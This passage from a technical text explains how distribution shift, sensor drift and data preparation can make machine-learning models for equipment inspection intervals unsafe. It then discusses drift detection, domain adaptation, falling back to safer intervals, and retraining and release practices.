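In medicine, holding out a group of patients is ethically difficult because they lose the benefit of the risk score. The situation is often reversed in maintenance. If the model only lengthens intervals, the held-out sample gets more inspections than the rest of the fleet. The main drawbacks are the extra labour and downtime, plus the damage technicians sometimes do when they open a sound machine. An operator could reasonably accept these drawbacks even for safety-critical parts.

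If the model also raises alerts, withholding them for equipment in the sample could leave a dangerous defect in service. That may be acceptable for a pump with a spare, where the owner bears the whole loss, but it is much harder to defend for an aircraft or a train, whose passengers have not agreed to the experiment. The operator can instead keep the old inspections, act on every alert, and record what technicians find in each part they remove. The model then influences the sample, but the operator can tell from the records which removals the model caused and whether they were justified.

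The old interval is usually the easier choice legally, because it has already been approved and inspecting more often than required normally still complies. Running a sample beyond the approved interval, or leaving a defect in place after it exceeds its limit, would normally need permission from whoever approves the schedule. For a safety-critical part, it is better to use a test rig to find out how long a known defect takes to cause failure.

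A sample of components kept on the old interval shows how often defects arise, but the operator also needs to know how fast they grow before choosing a longer interval. The sample also has little statistical power when defects are rare. If one component in 1,000 develops a defect each period, a sample of 100 would produce about one defect every ten periods, and the operator might retrain the model several times before the first one appeared.

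## Changes in equipment, operation and sensors

A model can go out of date even when maintenance has not biased its records. Operators may run a machine under heavier loads, a supplier may change a part, or a sensor may slowly lose accuracy. Each of these causes a distribution shift, a difference between the model's training data and the data it receives in use. The software still produces intervals in the usual format, so users cannot tell from the interval alone that the training data no longer apply.

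### Three changes to one pump

Suppose an operator trained a model to estimate the remaining life of a pump's bearing from vibration, temperature and load, using data from pumps running steadily at about 60% of full load.

The operator then moves one pump to a process that runs it at 95% load. Its readings now fall outside the range of most training records, though a given vibration at a given load may still correspond to the same remaining life. This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. The model has to extrapolate, and its estimates at this load may be badly wrong.

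When a new supplier's bearings are made of steel that cracks faster, a bearing at a given vibration level has less life left, even though vibration and load look the same as before. Statisticians call this concept shift, a change in the relation between the model's inputs and failure.

Then the plant adopts a cleaning fluid that attacks the pump's rubber seal. Pumps start to fail through leaks, a new failure mode that appears in no training record and can't be predicted from the bearing's vibration.

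If x stands for the readings and y for the time and manner of failure, their joint probability is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Covariate shift changes P(x), and concept shift changes P(y | x). A new failure mode also changes P(y | x) by adding an outcome absent from the training data.

Each change requires different data. Failure records from other pumps at 95% load would supply what is missing for the relocated pump. They would not help with the new bearings, because the operator can learn how those fail only from their own failures, teardowns or rig tests. The seal may need another sensor or a visual check, since the present readings contain no information about it.

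Covariate shift can make a fleet-wide interval unsafe even if the model correctly estimates the risk of failure at every load. Suppose the chance of failure within the interval is 0.5% for lightly loaded pumps and 4% for heavily loaded ones. If 10% of the pumps are heavily loaded, the average risk is 0.85%, which is within a 1% limit. If production grows until half the pumps are heavily loaded, the average rises to 2.25%. This is one form of recommendation drift, a change over time in the intervals a model recommends or in the risk of following an unchanged recommendation.

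### Where the changes come from

One cause can produce more than one kind of shift, as these invented examples show.

| Cause | Example | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A train moves to a line with tighter curves | Inputs; wheels may also wear in a new pattern |
| Load | A pump runs nearer its maximum | Inputs; cracks may also grow faster |
| Climate | An aircraft moves to a desert base | Inputs; sand may add a new kind of wear |
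| Ageing | A 20-year-old gearbox has looser fits than any in the records | Inputs and their relation to failure |
| Redesigned part | A lighter gear replaces the original | Relation to failure; perhaps a new failure mode |
| New supplier | Bearings come from a different steel | Relation to failure |
| Repair | A welded housing vibrates differently | Inputs; the weld may crack |
| Software update | A controller runs the engine hotter for the same thrust | Inputs and the rate of wear |

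*A Review for Domain Adapted Continual Deep Learning Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2026), a preprint on bearings, lists similar causes. It adds that nominally identical bearings can deteriorate differently because of manufacturing differences and past use. Even fitting a new bearing of the same model therefore introduces a small shift.

An inspection interval set in flight hours can hide a change of route. *Domain adaptation via alignment of operation profile for Remaining Useful Lifetime prediction* treats the phases of a flight, such as take-off, cruise and descent, separately because the readings differ between them. An interval of 500 flight hours contains about 83 take-offs on six-hour flights and 500 on one-hour flights. If most of a part's wear happens at take-off, an aircraft that moves from the longer flights to the shorter ones can accumulate up to six times as much wear between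 inspections.

### When the P-F interval shortens

The earlier example assumed a P-F interval of 600 hours and a 90% probability of detection at each inspection. With inspections every 300 hours, the worst-case chance that all of them would miss the defect was 1%.

Now suppose the P-F interval falls to 400 hours while inspections stay 300 hours apart. In the worst case, the defect becomes detectable just after an inspection. Technicians get one chance to find it, at hour 300, and the part fails before the next inspection at hour 600. The worst-case probability of a miss is now 10%. To bring it back to 1%, the operator would have to inspect every 200 hours.

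A modest increase in load could shorten an interval from 600 hours to 400. In many steels, the growth rate of a fatigue crack rises roughly with the cube of the stress range, so about 15% more stress would make cracks grow 1.5 times as fast.

The change would appear only slowly in the failure record. If defects start at random times, a third of them still get two inspections and the rest get one, so the average chance of a miss rises from 1% to 7%. A fleet with five such defects a year would go from one missed failure every 20 years to one about every three. An operator could easily complete several more escalations before the first failure.

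### How sensors go wrong

A shift can also come from the instruments, while the machine stays the same. Thai, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Sensor Degradation on Measurement Uncertainty in Prognostics and Maintenance Decision-making*, reviewed 85 papers on the subject. Many of the models they describe are variations on one equation:

reading = gain × true value + bias + noise

A healthy sensor has a gain of 1, no bias and little noise. Sensor drift is a gradual change in the reading that does not come from the equipment being monitored, such as a bias that grows by a fraction of a degree each month. Thermocouples age through chemical reactions and loosening contacts, and platinum thermometers become unstable as their wires oxidise. Dust on a hot-wire air flow meter also causes drift.

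A sensor that loses gain responds too weakly. An ultrasonic sensor can lose signal strength as its bond to the metal deteriorates, and many acoustic sensors lose sensitivity above roughly 500 to 700°C. Some sensors become slow, so a short temperature peak may end before they register it. Others stop working altogether. Thai and colleagues mention wind gauges that stick in one position, where they may keep sending a plausible value.

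Recalibrating or replacing a sensor can cause a sudden shift in its readings. Suppose an operator trained a model on temperatures that were all 3°C too high. After a technician corrects the sensors, every bearing appears 3°C cooler than the training bearings did at the same stage of wear, so the model recommends longer inspection intervals. The new readings are accurate, but the operator needs to retrain the model or adjust its inputs.

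### From a biased reading to an interval that is too long

In this invented example, a bearing runs at 82°C, 12°C hotter than a healthy bearing would at the same load. The model estimates the median remaining useful life in hours as 12,000 divided by this excess, which gives 1,000 hours. With the lognormal spread used earlier and a 1% risk limit, the inspection interval is 394 hours.

If the thermometer reads 4°C low, the chain goes as follows:

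1. The recorded temperature is 78°C and the excess is 8°C.
2. The estimated median life rises to 12,000 / 8 = 1,500 hours.
3. The risk rule lengthens the interval to 592 hours.
4. The bearing's true median life is still 1,000 hours, so its chance of failing within the interval is about 9%.

The model's prediction interval does not account for a faulty thermometer, because it reflects the errors in training data that came from working thermometers. A calibration test on those old records would give a good result despite the fault.

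A fault in another sensor can cause the same error. If the load sensor reads too high, the software may predict that a healthy bearing would run at 74°C. The excess is again 8°C, but checking the bearing's own thermometer would not reveal the fault because that thermometer is accurate. Slow drift is also hard to notice. If wear adds 1°C a month to the excess while the thermometer reads a further 1°C too low each month, the measured excess stays constant and the bearing appears to have stopped deteriorating.

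A bias in the other direction brings inspections forward and wastes labour. Operators are more likely to investigate this error because technicians keep opening machines and finding nothing wrong.

### How data preparation can hide a fault

Normalisation puts readings on a common scale, usually by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. It can remove a constant bias and allow comparisons between machines, but it can also remove signs of wear. If a bearing's excess temperature rises by 0.1°C a day and the software subtracts the average of the latest 30 days, the result is always about 1.45°C, whether the bearing is 6°C or 12°C too hot.

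Dividing a sensor's readings by their recent standard deviation can hide a loss of gain. If the sensor loses half its sensitivity, the level and variation of its readings both halve, so the normalised readings look like those of a sound sensor and an engineer who checks only these will not find the fault.

Choosing a baseline is especially risky after a sensor is replaced. Suppose technicians fit a new thermometer when the bearing is already 6°C too hot, and the software takes that temperature as the new healthy level. When the true excess reaches 12°C, the model receives a value of only 6°C. It estimates a median life of 2,000 hours, and the rule gives an interval of 789 hours, during which the real chance of failure is about 28%.

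These choices also affect published comparisons. Gupta ran 1,080 experiments on the simulated engines of C-MAPSS, varying the network, the normalisation, the cap on remaining useful life and the length of the data window. According to the accompanying preprint, conclusions can depend on such preprocessing choices as well as on the model.

Imputation fills in missing values so that a model can still run. A common method repeats the last known reading. If the thermometer fails when the excess is 6°C, the software may still be supplying 6°C when the true figure reaches 12°C, which again leads to an interval of 789 hours. Filling the gap with the fleet average can be worse, since most bearings in a fleet are healthy. Readings also tend to go missing while a bearing is being damaged, because the same heat or shaking can damage its sensor or cable.

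An operator can reduce this danger by flagging every filled-in value and limiting how long such values may replace real readings. The operator also needs to keep the raw readings so that an engineer can check them for stuck values and sudden steps.

A change in sampling can make a model's predictions wrong even when each reading is accurate. The wind-turbine network described earlier uses the latest 50 daily values of a health indicator. If the operator started storing two values a day and still supplied the latest 50, the window would cover only 25 days. Wear would appear to advance half as fast, and the network would probably predict too long a life.

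Vibration data have a stricter limit, since the system must take more than 6,000 samples a second to capture a bearing signal at 3,000 Hz. Suppose a software update cuts the rate from 10,000 to 4,000 samples a second to reduce data transmission. If the system filters out high frequencies before sampling, the signal disappears. Without the filter, the signal appears falsely at 1,000 Hz, where the model may associate it with something else.

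### Telling a worn sensor from a worn machine

Readings from a single sensor can't show whether it has drifted. An apparent excess of 8°C could be a true excess of 8°C with no bias, or a true excess of 12°C with a bias of −4°C. Separating the true excess from the bias requires a second measurement or an assumption about how each changes.

Many papers in the review by Thai and colleagues use a Kalman filter, which can track the machine's wear and the sensor's bias together. The filter updates its estimates of these hidden quantities with each new reading. Several papers report better life predictions with this method, but the estimates depend on assumptions about how the machine wears and the sensor drifts.

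Another approach compares readings at several operating points. A fixed thermometer bias doesn't depend on load, whereas the heat from a damaged bearing usually does. Thai and colleagues' method for gas turbines, which uses several operating points, correctly identified the faulty components in five test cases, but they conclude that good techniques for separating sensor deterioration from machine deterioration are still lacking.

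An operator can also allow for the sensor's age when interpreting a clean reading. Suppose a bearing has a 10% chance of being defective. If the monitor detects 90% of defects and gives no false alarms, a clean reading lowers that chance to 1.1%. If age has reduced detection to 50%, the same clean reading lowers it only to

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

The review covers a 2017 study by van Oosterom and colleagues, who model a sensor whose detection probability falls as it ages. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, the framework described earlier for sequences of maintenance choices, to determine when to inspect the machine and when to replace the sensor.

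In a risk calculation by Aldrin and colleagues that the review summarises, deteriorating sensors on aircraft structures raised the probability of failure but slightly reduced total maintenance costs, because they led to fewer repairs. An operator who judges a monitoring programme by its repair costs could therefore mistake deteriorating sensors for an improvement.

A physical inspection independently checks the sensor, provided that the technician measures the same condition with another instrument. For a machine that runs 3,000 hours a year, extending the inspection interval from 100 to 500 hours increases the time between these checks from about 12 days to two months. The operator may need to schedule sensor calibration separately, so that a longer inspection interval doesn't also let sensor faults persist for longer.

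### Domain adaptation

When conditions change, an operator often has plenty of new sensor readings but few or no new failures. Domain adaptation is meant to transfer a model from a source, where failure times are known, to a target, where they usually are not. The source might be an old fleet and the target a new one.

*Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* reviews the main methods. The first part of a neural network turns the readings into features, and the second part predicts remaining life from the features. Training minimises two quantities at once:

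total loss = prediction error on the source + λ × difference between source and target features

The weight λ sets how strongly training favours features that are similar across the two fleets. The difference between the fleets' features can be measured by comparing their statistics, such as how the features vary together, which is what the CORAL method compares. Adversarial methods instead train a second network to predict which fleet each reading came from, and adjust the features until that network can't distinguish the fleets.

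The main assumption is that engines with matching features have matching remaining lives. This is plausible when only the load or weather has changed, but it fails for the pump with the new supplier's bearings, where the readings already match but the lives differ. More generally, the review points out that aligning the overall distribution of features ignores how they relate to RUL.

Alignment can hide real wear. Suppose 20% of the bearings in the old fleet are badly worn, compared with 60% in the new one. If the method forces the features of the two fleets into the same distribution, only 20% of the new fleet's bearings can look badly worn, so at least 40% will look healthier than they are.

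Some methods try to avoid this by matching only machines at similar stages of life. Without failure times for the target, they often have to use the model's own predictions as provisional labels, so early errors can distort the adaptation. Many methods also assume a fixed target, according to the preprint on bearings, but a real fleet keeps changing.

Results on test data are uneven. *Target-specific Adaptation and Consistent Degradation Alignment for Cross-Domain Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Hou, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for transfers between operating conditions and tests it on C-MAPSS. *PEFT-MuTS* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that Hou and colleagues' method "completely fails" in its comparison. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, so this is weak evidence about which is better, but it suggests that a good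 result in one set-up may not carry over to another.

Li and Yairi (2026), in *Remaining Useful Life Prediction across Datasets via Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, find that a model adapted to a target dataset without its failure times performs far worse than one trained on the fully labelled target dataset. A few well-documented failures or teardowns from the new equipment may therefore help an operator more than a more elaborate method.

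Adapting a model can also make it perform worse than leaving it unchanged, which is called negative transfer. In *Reducing Negative Transfer in Domain Adaptation for Vibration Fault Diagnosis*, Knap and Jachymczyk tested for it on two laboratory bearing datasets, with changes in load, speed, sensor position and type of damage. The models identified faults rather than predicting remaining life. Negative transfer occurred repeatedly, especially in the harder transfers between loads.

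They also tried a safeguard that needs no fault labels. The software tracks how confident the adapted model is on the new data and whether the features are still becoming more alike. If confidence falls back and the features stop becoming more alike, it restores an earlier version of the model. This helped in some cases but did not reliably prevent the damage. Knap and Jachymczyk point out that a model can be confidently wrong, which is the failure an operator would most want to catch.

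### Adapting while the machine runs

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model from the unlabelled readings that arrive in service, without the original training data. Many versions change only the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values using their average and spread. The simplest version recalculates the average and spread from recent data.

Adaptation has had limited success on C-MAPSS. Across four methods and six transfers, it improved RUL predictions only when the source had more varied operating conditions than the target. For example, a model trained on the six conditions of FD002 would be a good candidate for adaptation to the single condition of FD001, but a model trained on FD001 would not be a good candidate for adaptation to FD002. Direction mattered in the same way with a second type of network and on the newer N-CMAPSS data.

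More elaborate updates brought little benefit. The methods that used optimisation all gave practically the same outputs when they could change only the scaling parameters of the batch-normalisation layers. Recalculating the averages matched or beat these methods in five of the six transfers.

Operators most need adaptation when a machine leaves familiar conditions for new ones, such as when a pump that has always run at 60% load starts running anywhere from 30% to 95%. The gains from adaptation didn't extend to changes in that direction, so collecting varied training data beforehand looks like the better protection.

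Recalculating averages in service also carries the risk described for normalisation. If a whole group of bearings wears together, their average rises, and the adapted network may treat the wear as normal.

*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (2025) addresses this problem by separating control settings and weather, which describe the machine's operating conditions, from the other sensor readings, which describe its response. If the load rises and the bearing warms up as expected, the machine has probably entered a new operating condition. A fault is more likely if the bearing warms up while the load stays the same. The method depends on accurate load and weather readings, so a biased load sensor could still make an overheating bearing look normal.

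An adapted model can also lose accuracy in its original conditions. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) reports this in image recognition. On one dataset, test-time adaptation lowered accuracy on the kinds of image used in training from 57.9% to 47.9%, and the paper's own method brought it back to 56.9%. A maintenance model that adapts to summer conditions might similarly lose accuracy when winter returns, though an image test can't show how much.

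A new failure mode is even harder to handle. Tian, Yu and colleagues note in *A test-time adaptation method using evidential deep learning* that conventional domain adaptation often fails when unfamiliar faults appear in operation, because it relies on a lot of target data collected beforehand. A model might learn to mark an unfamiliar pattern as unknown, but it can't learn how long a leaking seal will last without observations of leaking seals.

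### Shifts in service

These adaptation results come from simulations, test rigs and image collections. They show how a shift can make predictions less accurate, but not how often a shift has led an operator to miss a failure. Thai and colleagues call for real-world case studies of how degraded sensor data affect RUL predictions, and for projects that follow machines and their sensors over several years.

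The first Texas gearbox to fail was unlike the training cases, which makes it a partial example from the field. The team found the mismatch in a test on old records, so no one missed a failure because of a model's advice.

A well-documented case of data shift affecting a working model comes from outside maintenance. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a US online retailer that predicted which new customers would stop buying within a year. The retailer built its model in September 2013, but each outcome took a year to observe, so the training data included only customers who had joined by September 2012. In October 2012, the retailer had launched a much more generous promotion than any before it.

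The promotion attracted different customers, which changed the model's inputs. It also reversed a correlation in the data. Customers offered large discounts by email had been more likely to leave, but after the promotion they were less likely to. The model's ranking score fell from 0.729 to 0.676, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. A second type of model had a similar drop. The change had happened a year before the retailer put the model into use, but the training data included no customers affected by it.

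The delay can be longer for maintenance models. If a wind-farm operator changed its bearing supplier today and the new bearings lasted as long as those in the first Texas gearbox to fail, the training data would contain no failures of the new bearings for about two years.

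## Detecting an outdated model and returning to a safe interval

Failures are usually too rare and come too late to show that an interval model is outdated, even though comparing them with its predictions is the surest test. The earlier fleet of 100 engines completes 600 intervals of 500 hours a year. If the failure risk is 1 in 1,000 per interval, the operator expects 0.6 failures a year. If a bad batch of bearings triples the risk, the expected number rises to 1.8. A year with no more than one failure is weak evidence that the model still works, because the chance of such a year is 88% at the original risk and still 46% at the tripled risk.

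An operator can't check a prediction that a part has 1,000 hours left until the part fails or runs longer than that, and can never check it if technicians replace the part early. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how such delays affect drift detection, using a simulated mental-health classifier. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A detector that compared predictions with outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began if outcomes were available immediately, but raised none before the simulation ended if they took months or years to arrive.

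Operators depend on indirect checks to detect an outdated model. As Jourdan (2024) points out in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, a plant with continuous access to the true outcomes would not need the model.

### Indirect checks and what they miss

Each check has limits, as shown by the three pump changes described earlier: a load increase from 60% to 95%, a new supplier's bearings that crack sooner at the same readings, and a cleaning fluid that attacks the seal.

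An input-distribution test compares recent sensor readings with those from the period when the model was known to work. It would detect the higher load but miss the new bearings, because their readings look normal. It would miss the seal too, unless the damage affects a measured quantity. It can also raise alarms about changes that don't affect the predictions.

In a sensor cross-check, the operator compares instruments that should agree, such as two thermometers on one bearing. This tests the instruments and gives no information about the steel. A thermometer that reads 4°C low would stand out, unless the same heat had aged both equally.

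Physical consistency checks test readings against known laws. For example, a pump can't deliver more power than its motor draws, so readings that imply otherwise point to a faulty sensor. These checks can miss small biases that leave readings within the physically possible range, and changes such as weaker steel, which violate no physical law. A model with physics built in still needs these checks. According to *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), most evidence that such models cope with changed conditions comes from conditions within the range of their training data.

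The model's uncertainty may also rise when readings are unfamiliar. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) suggests removing a compressor when the lower end of its prediction interval crosses a safety threshold, so greater uncertainty would lead to earlier removal. But a model can also report low uncertainty when its prediction is wrong. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested common scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs on medical survival models. The scores often separated familiar and unfamiliar cases poorly, and sometimes rated familiar cases as more unusual than unfamiliar ones.

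Inspection findings provide evidence about the machine itself. Suppose the model forecasts 20 defects in the next 400 inspections and technicians find 32. If the forecast were right, the chance of finding 32 or more would be about 0.8%. Comparing forecast and actual defects could reveal the weaker steel, especially if technicians record the size of each crack, but a bearing inspection would still miss the leaking seal. Lengthening the interval from 100 to 500 hours also reduces the check's statistical power, because it cuts the number of inspections by four fifths.

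Once outcomes arrive, the operator can test calibration directly. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses the probability the model gave to an outcome at or below the one observed. For a failed bearing, this is the predicted chance that it would fail by the time it did. These values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the predictions are calibrated, and cluster near 0 if bearings fail earlier than predicted.

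This test can detect the effect of any of the three changes on predicted failure times, but only after parts have failed. Farran's simulated test streams each had 2,500 outcomes after the change. A fleet with ten failures a year would take 250 years to produce that many. The method also detects only changes in calibration, so it does not flag a model that was overconfident from the start.

### A drift test step by step

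The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a common way to compare two sets of readings. For each feature, it finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_ref(v) − F_cur(v)|

F(v) is the share of records with a value of v or less. An operator of a pump fleet could apply it as follows, using a refinement that Jourdan developed for monitoring machine tools. (The numbers are invented.)

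1. **Reference window:** Store 2,000 records with ten features each, from machines held out of training.
2. **Current window:** Take the latest 200 records from service.
3. **Matching:** For each current record, find the most similar reference records whose known condition matches the condition the model now predicts. Keep each selected record once. Suppose this leaves 800.
4. **Statistic:** Calculate D for each feature.
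5. **Threshold:** Raise an alarm if any D is above 0.137.
6. **Action:** Stop lengthening intervals and have an engineer investigate. If the alarm persists in the next window, restore the fallback interval.

If 60% of the matched reference records show vibration of 3 mm/s or less but only 40% of the current ones do, D is at least 0.20 and the alarm goes off.

The threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm across all ten features, which the Bonferroni correction divides into 0.5% for each. At that level, the threshold is about 1.73 × √((800 + 200) / (800 × 200)) = 0.137.

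Jourdan added step 3. Wear changes slowly, so the latest 200 records may all come from moderately worn bearings, while the full reference set runs from new bearings to failed ones. An ordinary test would treat that difference as drift. On a set of milling-tool data, matching reduced false alarms. The calculated false-alarm rate is still approximate, because successive readings from one pump are not independent and the current records determine which reference records the test uses. Running the test on past periods known to be sound gives a more realistic rate.

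A lasting defect in the machine can look the same as a drifting sensor, so when the model's task is to detect such defects, Jourdan recommends that the operator instead re-examine the model at set times or after known events. For an interval model, those events could include a new bearing supplier, a software update or a sensor replacement. This covers some changes that no test of the readings would detect, provided the purchasing department tells the people who run the model.

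### False alarms and detection delay

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. Suppose an operator checks 100 pumps once a day, comparing each bearing's temperature with the value expected for its load. The difference normally varies with a standard deviation of 1°C. Then one thermometer starts reading 2°C low. If the daily variations are independent and normally distributed, the results are as follows.

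| Alarm when the reading is low by | False alarms a year across 100 pumps | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 830 | 2 days |
| 3°C | 49 | 6 days |
| 4°C | 1 | 44 days |

A pump that runs 3,000 hours a year would run about 360 hours in those 44 days, which is most of a 500-hour inspection interval.

Averaging can reduce both false alarms and detection time when a fault persists. The mean of four days has a standard deviation of only 0.5°C. If the alarm goes off when that mean is 1.5°C low, the operator gets about 12 false alarms a year and detects the fault in about five days. However, even a very large fault may go undetected for up to four days, until the next average is calculated.

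In *Health Monitoring and Drift Detection of Bearing Using Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, Saha, Islam and colleagues made a similar gain in detecting the start of wear in test bearings. A steadier change score let them lower the alarm threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 for one vibration measure. They use "drift" to mean bearing wear, not an outdated model.

The amount of data can also affect how often a detector raises false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census income data that had not changed. The population stability index, a widely used measure that compares the shares of records in a set of bins, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of only 1.6 days with 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test averaged fewer than 0.5 days with alarms at every sample size. Another detector also had few false alarms,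 but it missed nearly all the real shifts that Singh introduced. Singh says that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, although the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. As Farran notes, a daily calibration check at the 5% level will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year. Even monthly checks would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of doing so if the tests were independent. Farran's method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, but takes much longer to detect a change that affects only some kinds of input.

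### Drift alarms for disks and computing jobs

In *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring* (2025), Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Leibniz University Hannover tested whether operators could use alarms that need no failure records to decide when to retrain a model. They used data on hard disks from 2015 and on computing jobs at Google from 2011 and Alibaba from 2020. The disks wear out, but none of the data came from industrial machinery such as pumps or engines.

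The table compares three policies by how well the model separated failures from non-failures, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The drift alarm applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the features that most influenced the model's predictions.

| Data | Never retrained | Retrained every period | Retrained on a drift alarm | Periods with retraining under the alarm policy |
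|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disks | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 78% |
| Google jobs | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 89% |
| Alibaba jobs | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 35% |

The team concludes that drift alarms can largely preserve accuracy with less retraining and labelling. The saving was substantial only for the Alibaba jobs, which cover two months. On the other two datasets, the alarm went off so often that the model was retrained almost every period, so similar accuracy was to be expected.

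The detectors were much less convincing at identifying harmful changes. The published table of detection rates appears to have two rows swapped. If the accompanying text is right, the detectors caught only 5 to 9% of the changes that significantly affected the disk model's error rate. Results also varied between tests, and one detector found 66% of such changes in the Alibaba data but never triggered retraining in the simulated deployment. An operator couldn't rely on these detectors alone to decide when a longer inspection interval had become unsafe.

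### A changed fleet or a broken data feed

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. If recorded vibration falls across a fleet, the pumps may be running at lighter loads, or a fault in the data system may be replacing missing readings with zeros. Retraining might help in the first case, but in the second it would teach the model to treat missing data as a sign of health.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate the effects of data faults from those of changes in the fleet by recreating both on older data whose outcomes are known. If 30% of current vibration readings are missing, the engineer deletes 30% of the old ones and fills them in the way the live system does. The engineer then gives more weight to old records that resemble the current fleet, using only features that the fault has not affected. Running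 the model on these records gives an estimate of its present accuracy. Repeating the test without the data fault shows how much fixing it would help.

The method usually gave better estimates than treating every change as a change in the population. In one test, a model predicted which customers would leave a music service while some of the data were missing. The method's estimates of the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases found, were off by 6.8 points on average. The error was 9.9 points when adjusting only for a changed population and 11.2 when assuming no change.

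These experiments used simulated data faults, and the main ones assumed that engineers had already identified each fault correctly. None of the datasets concerned maintenance. In a 12-week example, the method also missed a sharp fall in accuracy that occurred as the share of customers who left nearly doubled. The new supplier's bearings would mislead domain adaptation, and they could mislead this method too.

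### Restoring the fallback interval

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the model may still be good enough. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) therefore uses detection to trigger validation. The machines keep running during validation, and an inspection interval that is too long can lead to the loss of an engine. Returning to the shorter fallback interval takes extra labour, but the operator has good reason to do it before the cause is known.

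General machine-learning practice can leave an outdated model in use. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes software that retrains a model only if it has detected drift, at least 70% of the records in the training window have known outcomes, and accuracy has clearly fallen. Otherwise, it alerts a person and keeps using the current model. In a maintenance fleet, the outcomes would nearly always be missing, so an outdated model could continue to set intervals for years. An alert about an interval model therefore needs to trigger a change in the interval as well.

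The operator should define the triggers before a longer interval takes effect. These triggers could include a sensor that has sent no data for a set time, a persistent drift alarm, more or larger defects than forecast, or a failure that the model did not predict. The response should match the scope of the problem. A dead sensor affects one engine, but a change in bearing steel affects every engine with the new bearings.

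When a trigger occurs, the operator stops that version of the model from extending any more intervals and restores the fallback interval. Restoring the fallback interval doesn't by itself protect machines that have already run past it. Suppose 100 engines on a 500-hour interval are spread evenly between inspections when the operator returns to 100 hours. About 80 have already run more than 100 hours since their last inspection. If the scheduling software sets the next inspection 100 hours from now, an engine at 480 hours will reach 580, which is longer than even the extended interval allowed.

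The workshop therefore has to count the new due date from the last inspection, and overdue engines need an inspection now. It should start with those that have run longest or work hardest, without using the suspect model to rank them. At ten inspections a day, the workshop would need about ten days to clear the backlog. Engines that can't safely wait have to stop, unless an independent check provides enough protection.

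An operator that cut its inspection team after extending the inspection interval from 100 to 500 hours may no longer have enough technicians to return to 100-hour inspections. If each engine runs 3,000 hours a year, the fleet needs about 1.6 inspections a day at the 500-hour interval and 8.2 at the 100-hour interval.

The old interval can also be too long if the equipment has changed. In the earlier example, the P-F interval shortened from 600 to 400 hours, so inspections were needed every 200 hours instead of every 300. If the first overdue engines have larger defects than expected, the operator may need an interval shorter than the fallback.

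Engineers then look for the cause in the raw data, the sensors and the inspected parts. If a thermometer was wrong, they can repair it, confirm its readings with another instrument and test the existing model again. If the bearings have changed, the operator needs new evidence about how those bearings fail and has to justify the longer interval again from the start. In either case, a few days of good readings after an alarm are not enough to justify the longer interval.

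### Frozen models, retraining and release

A frozen model keeps the same parameters until somebody replaces it, so engineers can test the exact version that sets the intervals and reproduce its results later. However, the model becomes less reliable as the equipment changes.

Scheduled retraining updates a model with new records at fixed times. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) describes it as the most common approach for failure-prediction models in computing. It can respond to gradual change without an alarm, but the model can also learn from faulty sensor data or from records biased by earlier maintenance decisions.

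Continual learning updates the model as data arrive. It can react fastest, but the model in use may no longer be the version engineers tested, and it can learn to treat a slow sensor fault as normal. For inspection intervals, a frozen model with occasional, tested replacements is the easiest to control. A continually learning model could still run alongside it and raise extra alerts.

*When to Retrain* (2026) stresses that the old model stays in use while its replacement is trained and deployed. An operator who already doubts the old model needs the fallback interval until then.

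Sadeghian and colleagues release a new model in two stages, first for 20% of cases and then for all of them, while the old model keeps running in parallel for comparison. The final decision uses only cases where exactly one model was right. Under their default rule, a new model that wins 15 of 25 such cases would just pass, although a model only as good as the old one would do at least that well about a fifth of the time. If the incoming data are corrupted, the procedure restores the old model and blocks retraining until the data have stayed clean for a set period or a time limit expires, though an expired time limit would be a poor reason to trust an inspection interval again.

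The procedure did not clearly beat simpler policies on 13 data streams, some of them partly simulated. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, removing the staged release improved the overall result on 11 of the streams. That calculation weights all wrong predictions equally, but a late inspection can do far more harm than an early one, so the case for cautious release is stronger in maintenance. The wait for a new model would also be longer there, because the procedure's default settings require about 6,400 observations between the start of a change and the release. An operator with few failures would have to rely largely on inspection findings and teardowns instead.

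During parallel running, a new interval model can calculate recommendations while the approved schedule stays in force. Engineers then examine the machines for which it recommends a much longer interval, and technicians check the condition of those machines at the normal inspection. This tests the model where a mistake would matter most, without delaying any inspections.

Version control lets the operator undo a release. For every interval, the operator should record the model version, training data, data-preparation code, alert thresholds and sensor calibration. Restoring an older model doesn't cancel inspection dates already set by the faulty version, so the records must also show which machines those dates apply to.

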